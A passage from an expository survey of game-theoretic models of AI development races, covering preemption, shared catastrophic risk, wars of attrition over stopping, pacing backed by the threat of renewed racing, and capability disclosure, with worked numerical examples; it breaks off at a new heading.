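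Real laggards do not always give up. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) cites the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera challenged it in 1998. In the paper's model, a firm's past research keeps raising its chance of success, so a firm that knows a lot can ease off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Whether a laggard gives up or tries to catch up therefore depends on how knowledge turns into discoveries, which is hard to observe in an AI race.

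These models are mostly about effort, but *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) is about timing. Suppose that launching first in month t is worth t to a company, up to a best date of month 24, and that coming second is worth 6. A company with no rival would wait until month 24. If there are two companies, each would rather launch in month 23 than come second in month 24, then in month 22, and so on back to month 6, when being first is worth no more than being second. The threat of preemption has then reduced the value of launching from 24 to 6. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from jumping ahead is small enough, there is another equilibrium in which both companies adopt late.

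### When a laggard gambles

Deploying a dangerous technology early can risk more than lost profit. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to make such a technology safe. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. More powerful versions raise both the chance of winning and the risk of disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. Enmity is below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

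Take two states that are tied at level 2. If both wait, each has an even chance of reaching level 3 first, so waiting is worth −e/2. Now let one of them try the weaker version. The attempt ends the race with probability a, which includes a probability d of disaster. Compared with waiting, the state gains a × e/2 and loses d, so it deploys early if

a × e > 2d.

If enmity is 0.5 and an attempt has a 40 per cent chance of ending the race, a state would accept a disaster risk of up to 10 per cent.

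A laggard at level 1 faces a higher risk for the same power, because the weak version is the best it can build and it does not yet understand that version well. It also has less to lose. If it would otherwise certainly lose the race, waiting is worth −e, and the same attempt is better than waiting if the risk of disaster is below 20 per cent. In the full model the laggard might still catch up, which is a reason to wait.

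Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on the laggard's hostility and ability. A capable laggard that hates the leader will take risks to compete, so the overall risk falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up, and the overall risk rises when it does. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would cut corners to catch up with an American weapon, but think Russia might.

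The leader's choice depends on what it expects from the laggard. It can wait if it expects both states to be careful once they are level. But if the laggard is about to gamble, the leader has an extra reason to deploy, since winning quickly would prevent a disaster caused by the laggard. This motive disappears when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it, though Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold.

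Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a 22 per cent risk of disaster, both states can hold back in equilibrium until they are level and then use the weaker version. The overall chance of disaster is then about 4 per cent. If safety research lowers the risk from the most powerful version to 15 per cent, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 16 per cent. Further safety improvements help, because the states are already taking the biggest risk they can. The 4 per cent is a best case, because Stafford and colleagues pick the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several.

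In the patent models, laggards quit to save money. The states in this model pay nothing for research, so they save nothing by quitting, and defeat itself harms them. The model therefore fits a government that fears domination better than a company deciding whether to fund another year of work.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is tempted to deploy is still put off by a high enough risk. The finance researcher David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy first. His model has two players, a leader that deploys AGI and a follower that does not. The leader pays an investment cost I. With probability π (pi) the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player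 D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels, and leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I.

Suppose Alder and Birch can each deploy an AGI that is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The winner takes all, so S = 0. Alder's expected payoffs are as follows.

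| Cost of a catastrophe to each company | Alder deploys first | Birch deploys first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 0 |

Deploying has a negative expected value in both rows, yet Alder is 70 better off deploying than letting Birch deploy. That difference stays the same even if the catastrophe is ten times worse.

Tan calls the range of prizes in which companies deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". If a catastrophe costs 500, Alder prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 137.5. A planner who counted both companies' losses would wait for a prize of 262.5. If the catastrophe costs 5,000, the region still starts at 12.5 but extends to 1,262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens it.

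For the same reason, Tan expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. He cites as support the fact that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. This is weak evidence for the cancellation, because governments that did not believe the warnings would also have accelerated.

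### What the cancellation depends on

Following is worth −100 to Alder only if Birch actually deploys. Let ρ (rho) be the probability that Birch will deploy if Alder waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody does. Waiting is then worth −100ρ, and Alder should deploy only if ρ is above 30 per cent. When a catastrophe costs 5,000, the threshold is 93 per cent. In general, with S = 0, Alder deploys if

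πV − I > (1 − ρ)(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe cancels out of Alder's decision only when ρ = 1. If there is any chance that Birch will hold back, a large enough D makes Alder hold back too. With the payoffs in the table, the companies are in an assurance game, so a warning shot could matter a great deal if it convinced each company that the other had become more cautious.

Tan takes the rival's haste as given, but Fudenberg and Tirole's undercutting argument offers a possible explanation for it. Suppose a catastrophe costs 500 and AGI becomes one percentage point safer each month until it is completely safe. If both companies deploy in the same month, chance decides which is first. Once AGI is completely safe, leading is worth 90 and following 0, so if both companies wait until then, each can expect 45. But deploying alone a month earlier, at 99 per cent safety, is worth about 84. Each company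 would therefore deploy a month early, and since each expects the other to do so, it would deploy a month earlier still.

The undercutting continues until AGI is only 22 per cent safe, when another month of safety work is worth as much as the better chance of leading. Companies that started below that level would deploy with a 78 per cent chance of catastrophe and an expected payoff of about −384 each, though both could have had 45 by waiting. The undercutting starts because the companies expect that AGI will eventually be worth deploying. If its safety stayed at 80 per cent forever, neither company would have a deployment date to undercut, and waiting indefinitely would be an equilibrium for both.

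The argument also requires that either company can deploy in any month and that the other learns of it too late to respond. Tan makes an exception for reliable monitoring. If Alder can verify that Birch cannot deploy for a year, Alder can spend most of that year on safety. But he expects a sprint at the end, since a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

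The cancellation also fails if the follower suffers less than the leader. If Alder would lose only 100 instead of 500 in a catastrophe caused by Birch, following would be worth −20 to Alder, compared with −30 for leading. Tan draws the same contrast with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike survives as long as its enemy refrains too, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. Equal losses are a reasonable assumption for an AI that escapes all human control, but they are less plausible for accidents in a country's own power grid or armed forces.

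Fear of a catastrophe can speed up the race when a company thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If Alder thinks its own AGI would be safe with 80 per cent probability but Birch's with only 70 per cent, its advantage from leading rises from 70 to 120 when a catastrophe means a loss of 500, and to 570 when the loss is 5,000. Tan calls the addition a "saviour premium" and attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If Alder instead thought Birch's AGI was 90 per cent safe, it would much rather let Birch win when the loss is 5,000. The premium is probably more common than this reverse case, since each company has reason to overrate its own precautions.

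If the winner doesn't take all and the follower gets a share of the prize, the catastrophe still cancels out, but the remaining advantage of leading shrinks. In the example, this advantage disappears once the follower's share reaches about 44 per cent.

Tan disagrees with the RAND researchers, in whose model a large enough shared loss makes mutual caution an equilibrium. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, saying that the RAND model describes the period before a race, when each side can still choose restraint, while Tan's describes a race in which the rival is already accelerating. In both models, a country does best to accelerate if its rival does, however large the loss. The models differ in whether each side can still believe that the other might stop, which is a question about governments and companies that cannot be answered with Tan's algebra.

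### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they do not change the payoffs. His first remedy is a liability that only the leader bears, so that it does not cancel out. A regulator would require the leader to post a deposit before deployment, either in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. The leader would forfeit the deposit if it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. The money has to be paid in advance because nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe.

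In Tan's equations, a deposit of 2D makes the leader as cautious as a planner who counts both players' losses. In the example, 2D is 1,000, although any deposit above 350 would stop Alder from deploying for a prize of 100. These figures assume that the leader loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20 per cent chance. But Tan also says that a leader who deploys without certification would forfeit the deposit whether or not any harm followed. If the loss is certain, the deposit needs to be only a fifth as large, so 200 would have the same effect as 1,000, and a little over 70 would stop Alder.

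Even the smaller sum is unaffordable if D represents the end of civilization. Tan accepts this and considers the rule more useful for survivable disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A partial deposit would still make early deployment less attractive, but a leader that expects total dominance might pay it and deploy early anyway.

Tan's other remedy, prize-sharing, is meant to weaken that temptation. Under a windfall clause, the winner promises part of its gains to others. For the companies to wait as long as the planner would, the follower's share has to be

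S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is about 48 per cent in the example and approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse. At exactly one half, neither company wants to lead, because the leader alone pays the cost of deployment.

A promise to share is useful only if the loser can rely on it after the race. Tan's players race because victory would give one of them decisive power over the other, and a winner with that much power could refuse to share. If the loser could still enforce the agreement, losing would be less disastrous than Tan assumes, and both sides would have less reason to rush.

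## Stopping first: slow detection and doubt about the rival

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms reach a stage where both want the race to end but may keep racing because neither wants to stop first.

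### When to stop

Each firm's technology advances at the same steady speed until the firm stops, and stopping is permanent. A firm that has stopped keeps earning profits from the technology it has built, but these shrink if its rival continues. The hazard rate depends only on the more advanced technology and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. It is as if a disaster would occur when the leading firm's technology reached some unknown level of capability.

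Suppose Alder and Birch are level and Alder earns v a year. If both stop now, Alder's future profits are worth v/r, where r is the rate at which it discounts the future. Now let Alder race alone for a short time t while Birch stands still. Alder earns vt in the meantime. Scaling raises its later profits by a proportion gt, but it loses them all with probability ht, where h is the hazard rate, and the delay reduces their value by a further rt. The total is approximately

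vt + (1 + gt − ht − rt) × v/r = v/r + (g − h)t × v/r.

Alder therefore gains by continuing as long as the proportional gain in profit, g, is greater than the hazard rate, h, and should stop once h reaches g. The discount rate drops out because the profits earned in the meantime make up for the delay.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit is its share of a prize that grows with its own technology. After Alder has raced for x years and Birch for y years, let Alder's prize be e^(0.3x) and its share e^x / (e^x + e^y). The proportional gain g then works out as 0.3 plus Birch's share, because a firm that scales up both enlarges its prize and takes share from its rival. Let the hazard rate start at 0.2 a year and grow as 0.2 × e^(0.4x). The stopping rule gives these dates:

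| Who decides | Gain from scaling (g) | Stops in year | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms, under a binding agreement | 0.3 | 1.0 | 22% |
| A monopolist, whose rival never started | falls from 0.8 towards 0.3 | 1.9 | 44% |
| A firm that treats a level rival as frozen | 0.8 | 3.5 | 78% |

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, then the most advanced technology in any equilibrium falls between the level where a monopolist would stop and the level where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival's technology was fixed. A firm that assumes this is too optimistic because it counts the share it would take from its rival by scaling up but ignores that its rival is scaling up too.

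The upper limit holds because neither firm would go on alone. If Alder stops in year 3.5, Birch sees this and stops too, since the hazard now outweighs even the gain from pulling ahead. Alder knows that Birch will follow, so it has no reason to go on either. The lower limit holds because the last firm still racing has a rival at least as advanced as the monopolist's, and in this model a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from scaling.

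Both firms would prefer to stop together in year 1.0, but watching each other isn't enough to make that happen. If Alder stopped then, Birch would keep racing alone until about year 2.3 and take much of Alder's share. In every equilibrium of this example, both firms stop in year 3.5. When shares respond nearly twice as strongly to a lead, the firms can stop at different times, both before the upper limit.

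The upper limit also depends on the danger ending when development ends. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard stay at its peak after both firms have stopped. Stopping then only prevents further increases, so the last firm compares g with h′/(r + h), where h′ is how fast the hazard rate is rising. With the numbers above, that ratio never reaches 0.4, while g is 0.8 for firms that are level, so their result no longer sets any limit on the race. The model therefore fits dangers that arise during training better than dangers from systems already in use.

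### Slow detection and the war of attrition

Now suppose that Birch learns of Alder's stop only after a monitoring lag of random length. Until then, Alder loses business to Birch, which is still improving, and the hazard continues. Until it hears of a stop, Birch can't tell whether Alder is still racing, and even then it doesn't learn when Alder stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh study this with a simpler example in which the firms have already passed the point where both should stop. A year of racing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25. The hazard rate is a constant 1 a year, so if the race continues, a catastrophe arrives after one year on average. The discount rate is 0.1. With an average lag of two years, the possible outcomes are worth the following to Alder, measured in years of current profit:

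| What happens | Value to Alder |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Birch stops now, and Alder stops when it finds out | 5.455 |
| Alder stops now, and Birch stops when it finds out | 3.243 |
| Both race until the catastrophe | 1.176 |
| Alder stops now, and Birch never does | 0.741 |

Alder and Birch each prefer stopping second to stopping first. This makes the game a war of attrition, a contest in which each side wants both to stop but prefers the other to stop first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1974 to explain contests between animals.

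Racing forever is an equilibrium if stopping first is worth no more than 1.176. As the lag in detecting a stop grows, the value of stopping first falls from nearly 10 towards 0.741, reaching 1.176 when the average lag is 15 years. With a longer lag, each firm does best to keep racing if it expects its rival to race until the rival learns of a stop. If both keep racing, a catastrophe is certain. The firms could still reach another equilibrium in which both stop at once.

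A detection lag of fifteen years is very long when a catastrophe is expected in one. Even if Birch had only a 6 per cent chance of noticing in time, Alder would do as well by stopping as by racing, because a safe future is worth much more than a race that ends in catastrophe. Slow detection alone is a weak explanation for an endless race in this example. It is more plausible if firms are impatient, since a lag of three years is enough at a discount rate of 0.5. A higher gain from scaling also makes an endless race easier to sustain, while a higher hazard rate makes it harder.

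With faster detection, every equilibrium in this example ends in a stop, but the firms may still waste time waiting for each other to stop first. If the average lag is one month, stopping first is worth 9.06 and stopping second 9.60, so the advantage of outlasting the rival is 0.54. Each firm loses 7.5 a year while both race, so 26 days of holding out cancel that advantage. If the average lag is one week, the advantage shrinks to 0.14 and seven days cancel it.

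Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general version of this result. Once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the average lag. The overshoot includes the time before the first firm gives in and the time its rival takes to notice. They assume that a racing rival keeps doing damage however far the technology has advanced, and that neither this damage nor the hazard rate grows without limit.

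### Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop

So far each firm has known that if it stopped and its rival found out, the rival would stop too. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a "crazy" type that never stops, an idea they take from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Their *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) describes a monopolist that faces one potential competitor after another. If the competitors think it might be a type that always fights, an ordinary monopolist can scare them off by fighting early. In an AI race, a reputation for never stopping has the opposite effect, because it removes the rival's reason to stop. A "crazy" type need not be irrational in the everyday sense, since a firm that believed there was no danger would behave the same way.

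Let p be the probability, in Alder's view, that Birch is willing to stop, and let Birch have the same view of Alder. Suppose the average lag is two years and willing firms plan to stop together today. Alder could wait for confirmation instead. If Birch is willing, waiting costs Alder 10 − 5.455 = 4.545. If Birch will never stop, waiting saves Alder 1.176 − 0.741 = 0.435. Alder therefore keeps to the plan if

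4.545p ≥ 0.435(1 − p), or p ≥ 8.7 per cent.

Without such a plan, somebody has to stop first. If a willing Birch would race until it learned of a stop, Alder gains 3.243 − 1.176 = 2.067 by stopping when Birch is willing, and loses 0.435 when it is not. Stopping first is then worthwhile only if p is above 17.4 per cent. These two thresholds separate three levels of trust:

- **Low trust, below 8.7 per cent.** No firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and a catastrophe is certain.
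- **Intermediate trust, between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent.** Willing firms may stop together at once or race forever. Both are equilibria.
- **High trust, above 17.4 per cent.** Firms can't all plan to race forever, because each would then do better to stop first.

Even with high trust, two willing firms might each hold out in the hope that the other gives in. Fudenberg and Koh put an upper limit on the chance that both hold out forever. Suppose p is 50 per cent, so the odds that Birch is willing are 1 to 1. Alder refuses to stop first only if the odds that Birch is willing and still racing are below 0.21 to 1, which is the 17.4 per cent threshold expressed as odds. If a willing Birch were more than 21 per cent likely to hold out forever, those odds would never fall that low, and a willing Alder would eventually stop. A race between willing firms can therefore go on forever only if each has at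 most a 21 per cent chance of holding out forever, so the chance that both do is at most 4.4 per cent.

That small figure applies only if both firms are willing to stop. If either is not, the hazard continues until there is a catastrophe. If p is 50 per cent for each firm independently, both are willing only a quarter of the time, so a catastrophe is at least 75 per cent likely. Trust counts as high in this model once p reaches 17.4 per cent, because stopping is then worth trying, but at that threshold a catastrophe is still at least 97 per cent likely.

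Beliefs can also change as the race continues. Suppose p is 50 per cent, willing firms were due to stop today, and Alder has delayed. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, a year without such news lowers the probability Alder gives to Birch being willing to stop to 38 per cent. If it takes six months on average, the same year lowers that probability to 12 per cent, because news of a real stop would probably have arrived by then. If willing firms had no plan to stop, hearing nothing would not change Alder's belief. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't change it either, because Alder's own racing keeps the hazard going and the chance of surviving the year is the same whether or not Birch has stopped.

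### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, since a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes it cheaper to wait for confirmation, which undermines a plan to stop together. With the same payoffs, the thresholds change as follows:

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 23.8% |
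| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 52.3% | 5.2% |

Two firms that each put p at 8.3 per cent can stop together if the lag is three years, because waiting for confirmation would mean years of extra danger. If the lag is two years, each would rather wait for proof, but neither trusts the other enough to stop first, so they race until the catastrophe. If the lag is six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and a plan to race forever no longer holds. The harmful range is an average lag of about seven months to about 2.3 years.

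The improvement at the end may be small. With a lag of six months and p at 8.3 per cent, Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever is still 89 per cent. With instant detection, it is 30 per cent. When p is 50 per cent and the lag is one month, the limit is only 0.3 per cent, even though the firms can no longer rely on stopping together. Faster detection therefore helps firms far more when they already have some trust in each other.

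The exact percentages depend on the chosen payoffs, but the reason for the reversal does not. An agreement that all firms stop on a set date can fail if some firms wait to check whether the others have stopped. If one firm stops first and the others follow, checking is part of the plan, so faster checks can only help.

### Knowing how capable the rival is

Fudenberg and Koh's firms advance at the same speed, so each knows how capable the other is until one of them stops. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study a race in which neither state can stop and they may not know each other's capability. They extend the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which public knowledge of capabilities could be more dangerous than private knowledge. Two states with random capabilities again choose a safety level, with s standing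 for safety and e for enmity.

The main change is that luck plays a part, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. A state that leads by d after allowing for precautions wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m, the decisiveness of the race, replaces 1/σ. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. When m is 20, it gives 88 per cent. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which any lead is certain to win.

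Disclosure reduces competition if states learn that they are far apart, because the laggard has little to gain by taking risks and the leader has little to fear. If they learn that they are close, they compete harder, because a small cut in safety could decide the race.

The second effect is easy to calculate for two states that know they are equally capable. The trade-off is the one that teams face in the 2013 model when they know nothing about capabilities, except that cutting safety by a small amount ε now raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. The gain of s × e × mε/4 balances the cost of ε/2 at

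s = 2 / (m × e),

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, equal states choose a safety level of 0.74 when m is 3, 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20. Close rivals thus become much more careful as luck matters more.

When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from weak states, as in the 2013 model. These states don't know whether their rival is also weak, and they restore their precautions more slowly as the race becomes less decisive. They also win more often, because luck plays a larger part. Private knowledge is therefore more dangerous than public knowledge in a race that depends heavily on luck, though the reverse can be true in a highly decisive race between hostile states. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, this reversal happens when m is 6. At any level of decisiveness, a state that does not know even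 its own capability is at least as careful on average as one that knows only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could work, and the United States was soon spending heavily on one. On this view, disclosure becomes less useful and more dangerous as the race nears its end. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid AI progress could lead states to take risks by convincing them that the race is more decisive than it is, though this is less of a concern if progress really has become predictable.

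If both states run dangerous tests, the loser's conduct also matters. Each state bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness, and the likely loser is often the more reckless of the two. When both states' precautions count equally and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, safety at an enmity of 0.9 is 55 per cent of what it would be if only the winner's precautions counted, provided that level was below the maximum.

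Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of disclosure with Cold War cases. Their example of a close public race is the one to launch a satellite. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own programme and reached orbit four months later. Their hidden case is South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. They use the missile race as an example of a wide gap that nobody could see. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production in 1957, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, but by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

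The cases make the mechanisms easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for the model. Each combination of gap and secrecy has only one case, and the states differed in many ways besides what they knew. The missile race also depended on a bluff, whereas states in the model can't mislead each other, because each knows the true range of capabilities its rival might have and neither chooses what to reveal.

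The two models imply different risks for inspections of AI developers. An inspector who confirms that Birch has stopped a training run may also learn how close Birch was to overtaking Alder. Knowing that Birch has stopped can help Alder decide to stop, but knowing how close Birch was could lead Alder to cut its precautions if the race resumes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only news is that the rival has stopped. An inspection that reported compliance and kept the details of capability confidential would come closest to that.

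## Pacing and pledges: restraint backed by a response

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. Real developers can slow down, see what a rival does and speed up again, which makes restraint less risky to try but easier to abandon. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this case, citing Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to pace the frontier of AI. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without a government forcing them to.

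### Speed, safety and profit

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is a hazard of catastrophe whenever at least one firm's capability is above the threshold, and none otherwise. The hazard may grow with the leader's distance above the threshold and doesn't depend on the other firm. Pausing doesn't remove it at once, because existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold catches up with them. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

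Suppose Alder and Birch are level and exactly on the threshold, which rises at half the maximum speed. Racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Both firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year. These rates are in the same proportions as those in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. Above the threshold, the hazard rate is a constant h a year.

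A profit that grows at rate x and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r − x) years of current profit. If both firms pace along the threshold at half speed, their profits grow at 5 per cent a year without risk, so pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4 years of profit to each. If both race, their profits grow at 10 per cent, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so racing is worth 1/(0.20 + h), or 3.45 years at a hazard of 9 per cent. Both firms are better off pacing once the hazard exceeds 5 per cent.

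First suppose that each firm has to fix its speed forever at the start. Alder's payoffs, in years of current profit, are then:

| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Alder races, Birch paces | Both race | Alder paces, Birch races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.00 | 5.56 | 4.35 | 3.03 |
| 9% a year | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.45 | 2.56 |
| 12% a year | 4.00 | 3.70 | 3.13 | 2.38 |

At 3 per cent, both firms prefer the race. At 9 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 12 per cent in an assurance game. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in every row because, once Birch is racing, Alder can't reduce the hazard by slowing down and would only fall behind.

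### What changes when firms can respond

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies for firms that can change speed at any time. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may slow down at once to let its rival catch up, race a little further first, or never slow down. Firms that are level race up to the threshold if they are below it and then move along it together.

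If level firms are already above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but only if the wait is short enough. In the example, with a hazard of 9 per cent, they will wait at most about 15 months. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they do better to race, because by pausing they would give up growth and still be exposed to the danger for most of the time.

Suppose that Alder is on the threshold and a year of racing ahead of Birch. If Alder slows to half speed, Birch needs two years to catch up. What Alder gains depends on what Birch does then:

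| Hazard | Alder keeps racing | Alder slows, and Birch paces after catching up | Alder slows, and both race after Birch catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | 3.45 | 3.70 | 3.40 |
| 12% a year | 3.13 | 3.70 | 3.22 |

At 9 per cent, Alder slows down only if it expects Birch to join it. At 12 per cent, it would slow down against a rival that it expected never to show restraint, because two safe years are worth losing the lead even if the race then resumes.

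The thresholds come from comparing the hazard with the cost of slowing down. Moving at speed g instead of full speed costs a firm (1 − g)α in profit growth, where α is the gain from its own progress. That is 10 percentage points in the example. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets back (1 − g)β, where β is the harm done by the rival's progress, so the net cost is only 5 points. Fudenberg and Koh's full result has three regions:

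- When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), or 5 per cent here, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is not.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, or 10 per cent here, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 10 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These results hold for subgame-perfect equilibria in which firms base their decisions only on current capabilities and the current threshold. The results also cover hazards that rise with distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh convert such a hazard into the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

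Faster safety research makes pacing easier, mainly because firms give up less growth by staying within the pacing limits. If the threshold rose at 80 per cent of the maximum speed, the two cutoffs in the example would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. Patience also helps when the hazard rises with distance, since a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years of a race.

The firms in this model count a catastrophe only as the end of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about losses to society. The lower region is worrying because both firms in the example would rather race, even though a hazard of 4 per cent a year adds up to a one-in-three chance of catastrophe within a decade. Better monitoring or more trust would not help, because neither firm wants the agreement.

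### The threat of renewed racing

Firms can also base their behaviour on what has happened before. The simplest such arrangement is the grim trigger in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, under which any departure from pacing starts a permanent race. If each firm can see the other's speed at once, cheating immediately sets off a mutual race. At a hazard of 9 per cent, the firm that cheats gives up 4 years of profit for 3.45.

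The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that will race forever. Above 10 per cent, this is no longer true in every situation, because a firm that is ahead would want to slow down. But the threat is unnecessary at that level, since racing alone is worth less than pacing even if the rival never reacts.

The arrangement is weaker when firms can't see each other's progress. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new capability is deployed and visible. A firm that cheats can race unseen for the length of the lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheat keeps its lead, which equals half a year of racing for every year of lag. At a hazard of 9 per cent, the value of cheating is 3.60 with a lag of one year and rises to 4, the value of pacing, with a lag of about 6.1 years.

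The acceptable lag shrinks as the firms' preference for pacing weakens, from about 3.5 years at a hazard of 8 per cent to 2 years at 7 per cent and 11 months at 6 per cent. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is just high enough for firms to want restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance by hosting evaluators from an outside organization such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI systems.

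In *Racing to Ruin*, firms doubted each other's willingness to stop, so faster detection could undermine a plan to do so. Here they know each other's incentives, and a shorter detection lag never makes pacing harder. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. If a model could cause a catastrophe from inside the laboratory, the hazard would start to rise before the rival had seen anything to respond to.

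A response can support risk-taking as well as restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that when profits grow fast enough compared with the discount and hazard rates, there is an equilibrium in which two firms take turns at risky development and both get higher payoffs than from pacing, so firms that cooperate need not do so in the safest way.

### Why high risk ends some races and not others

David Tan's conclusion that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy first also applies to one case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although it seems to conflict with the analysis above. If Alder and Birch are level and Birch is certain to race, Alder faces the same hazard whatever it does, so it does better to race, however high the hazard is.

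The difference is that after Alder slows down, Birch is ahead and the hazard depends on Birch alone. If the hazard is high enough, Birch gains by slowing down too, since a catastrophe would end its profits. Its threat to race regardless is therefore not credible, and Alder can slow down and rely on Birch's self-interest to protect them both. Fudenberg and Koh use the same reasoning to put an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that firms discount the future heavily enough and that safety advances at more than half the maximum speed.

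Tan's players have no such next move, because the first deployment ends the game. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the chance that AGI is safe rises with research time, but Tan compares leading with following at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future work. His follower has almost nothing to protect, since the winner takes everything. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh's leader earns profits for as long as it paces, and a firm that falls behind can catch up.

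The disagreement is therefore partly about the technology. If AI brings a gradual advantage that rivals can see and match, a high risk gives the leader a reason to slow down. If a single step brings permanent dominance, rivals cannot respond afterwards, and a player that expects its rival to take that step has no reason to wait.

Other models fall between these two. Abraham and colleagues find that a large shared cost makes mutual caution possible, but that both countries accelerating remains an equilibrium, much as in the 12 per cent row when speeds are fixed. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race even at an expected loss if there are enough of them. Having more firms could also weaken Fudenberg and Koh's result, which is for two firms, because a leader that slows down is safe only until its nearest rival overtakes it, and that may happen very soon in a crowded race.

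### Strategies that spread by imitation

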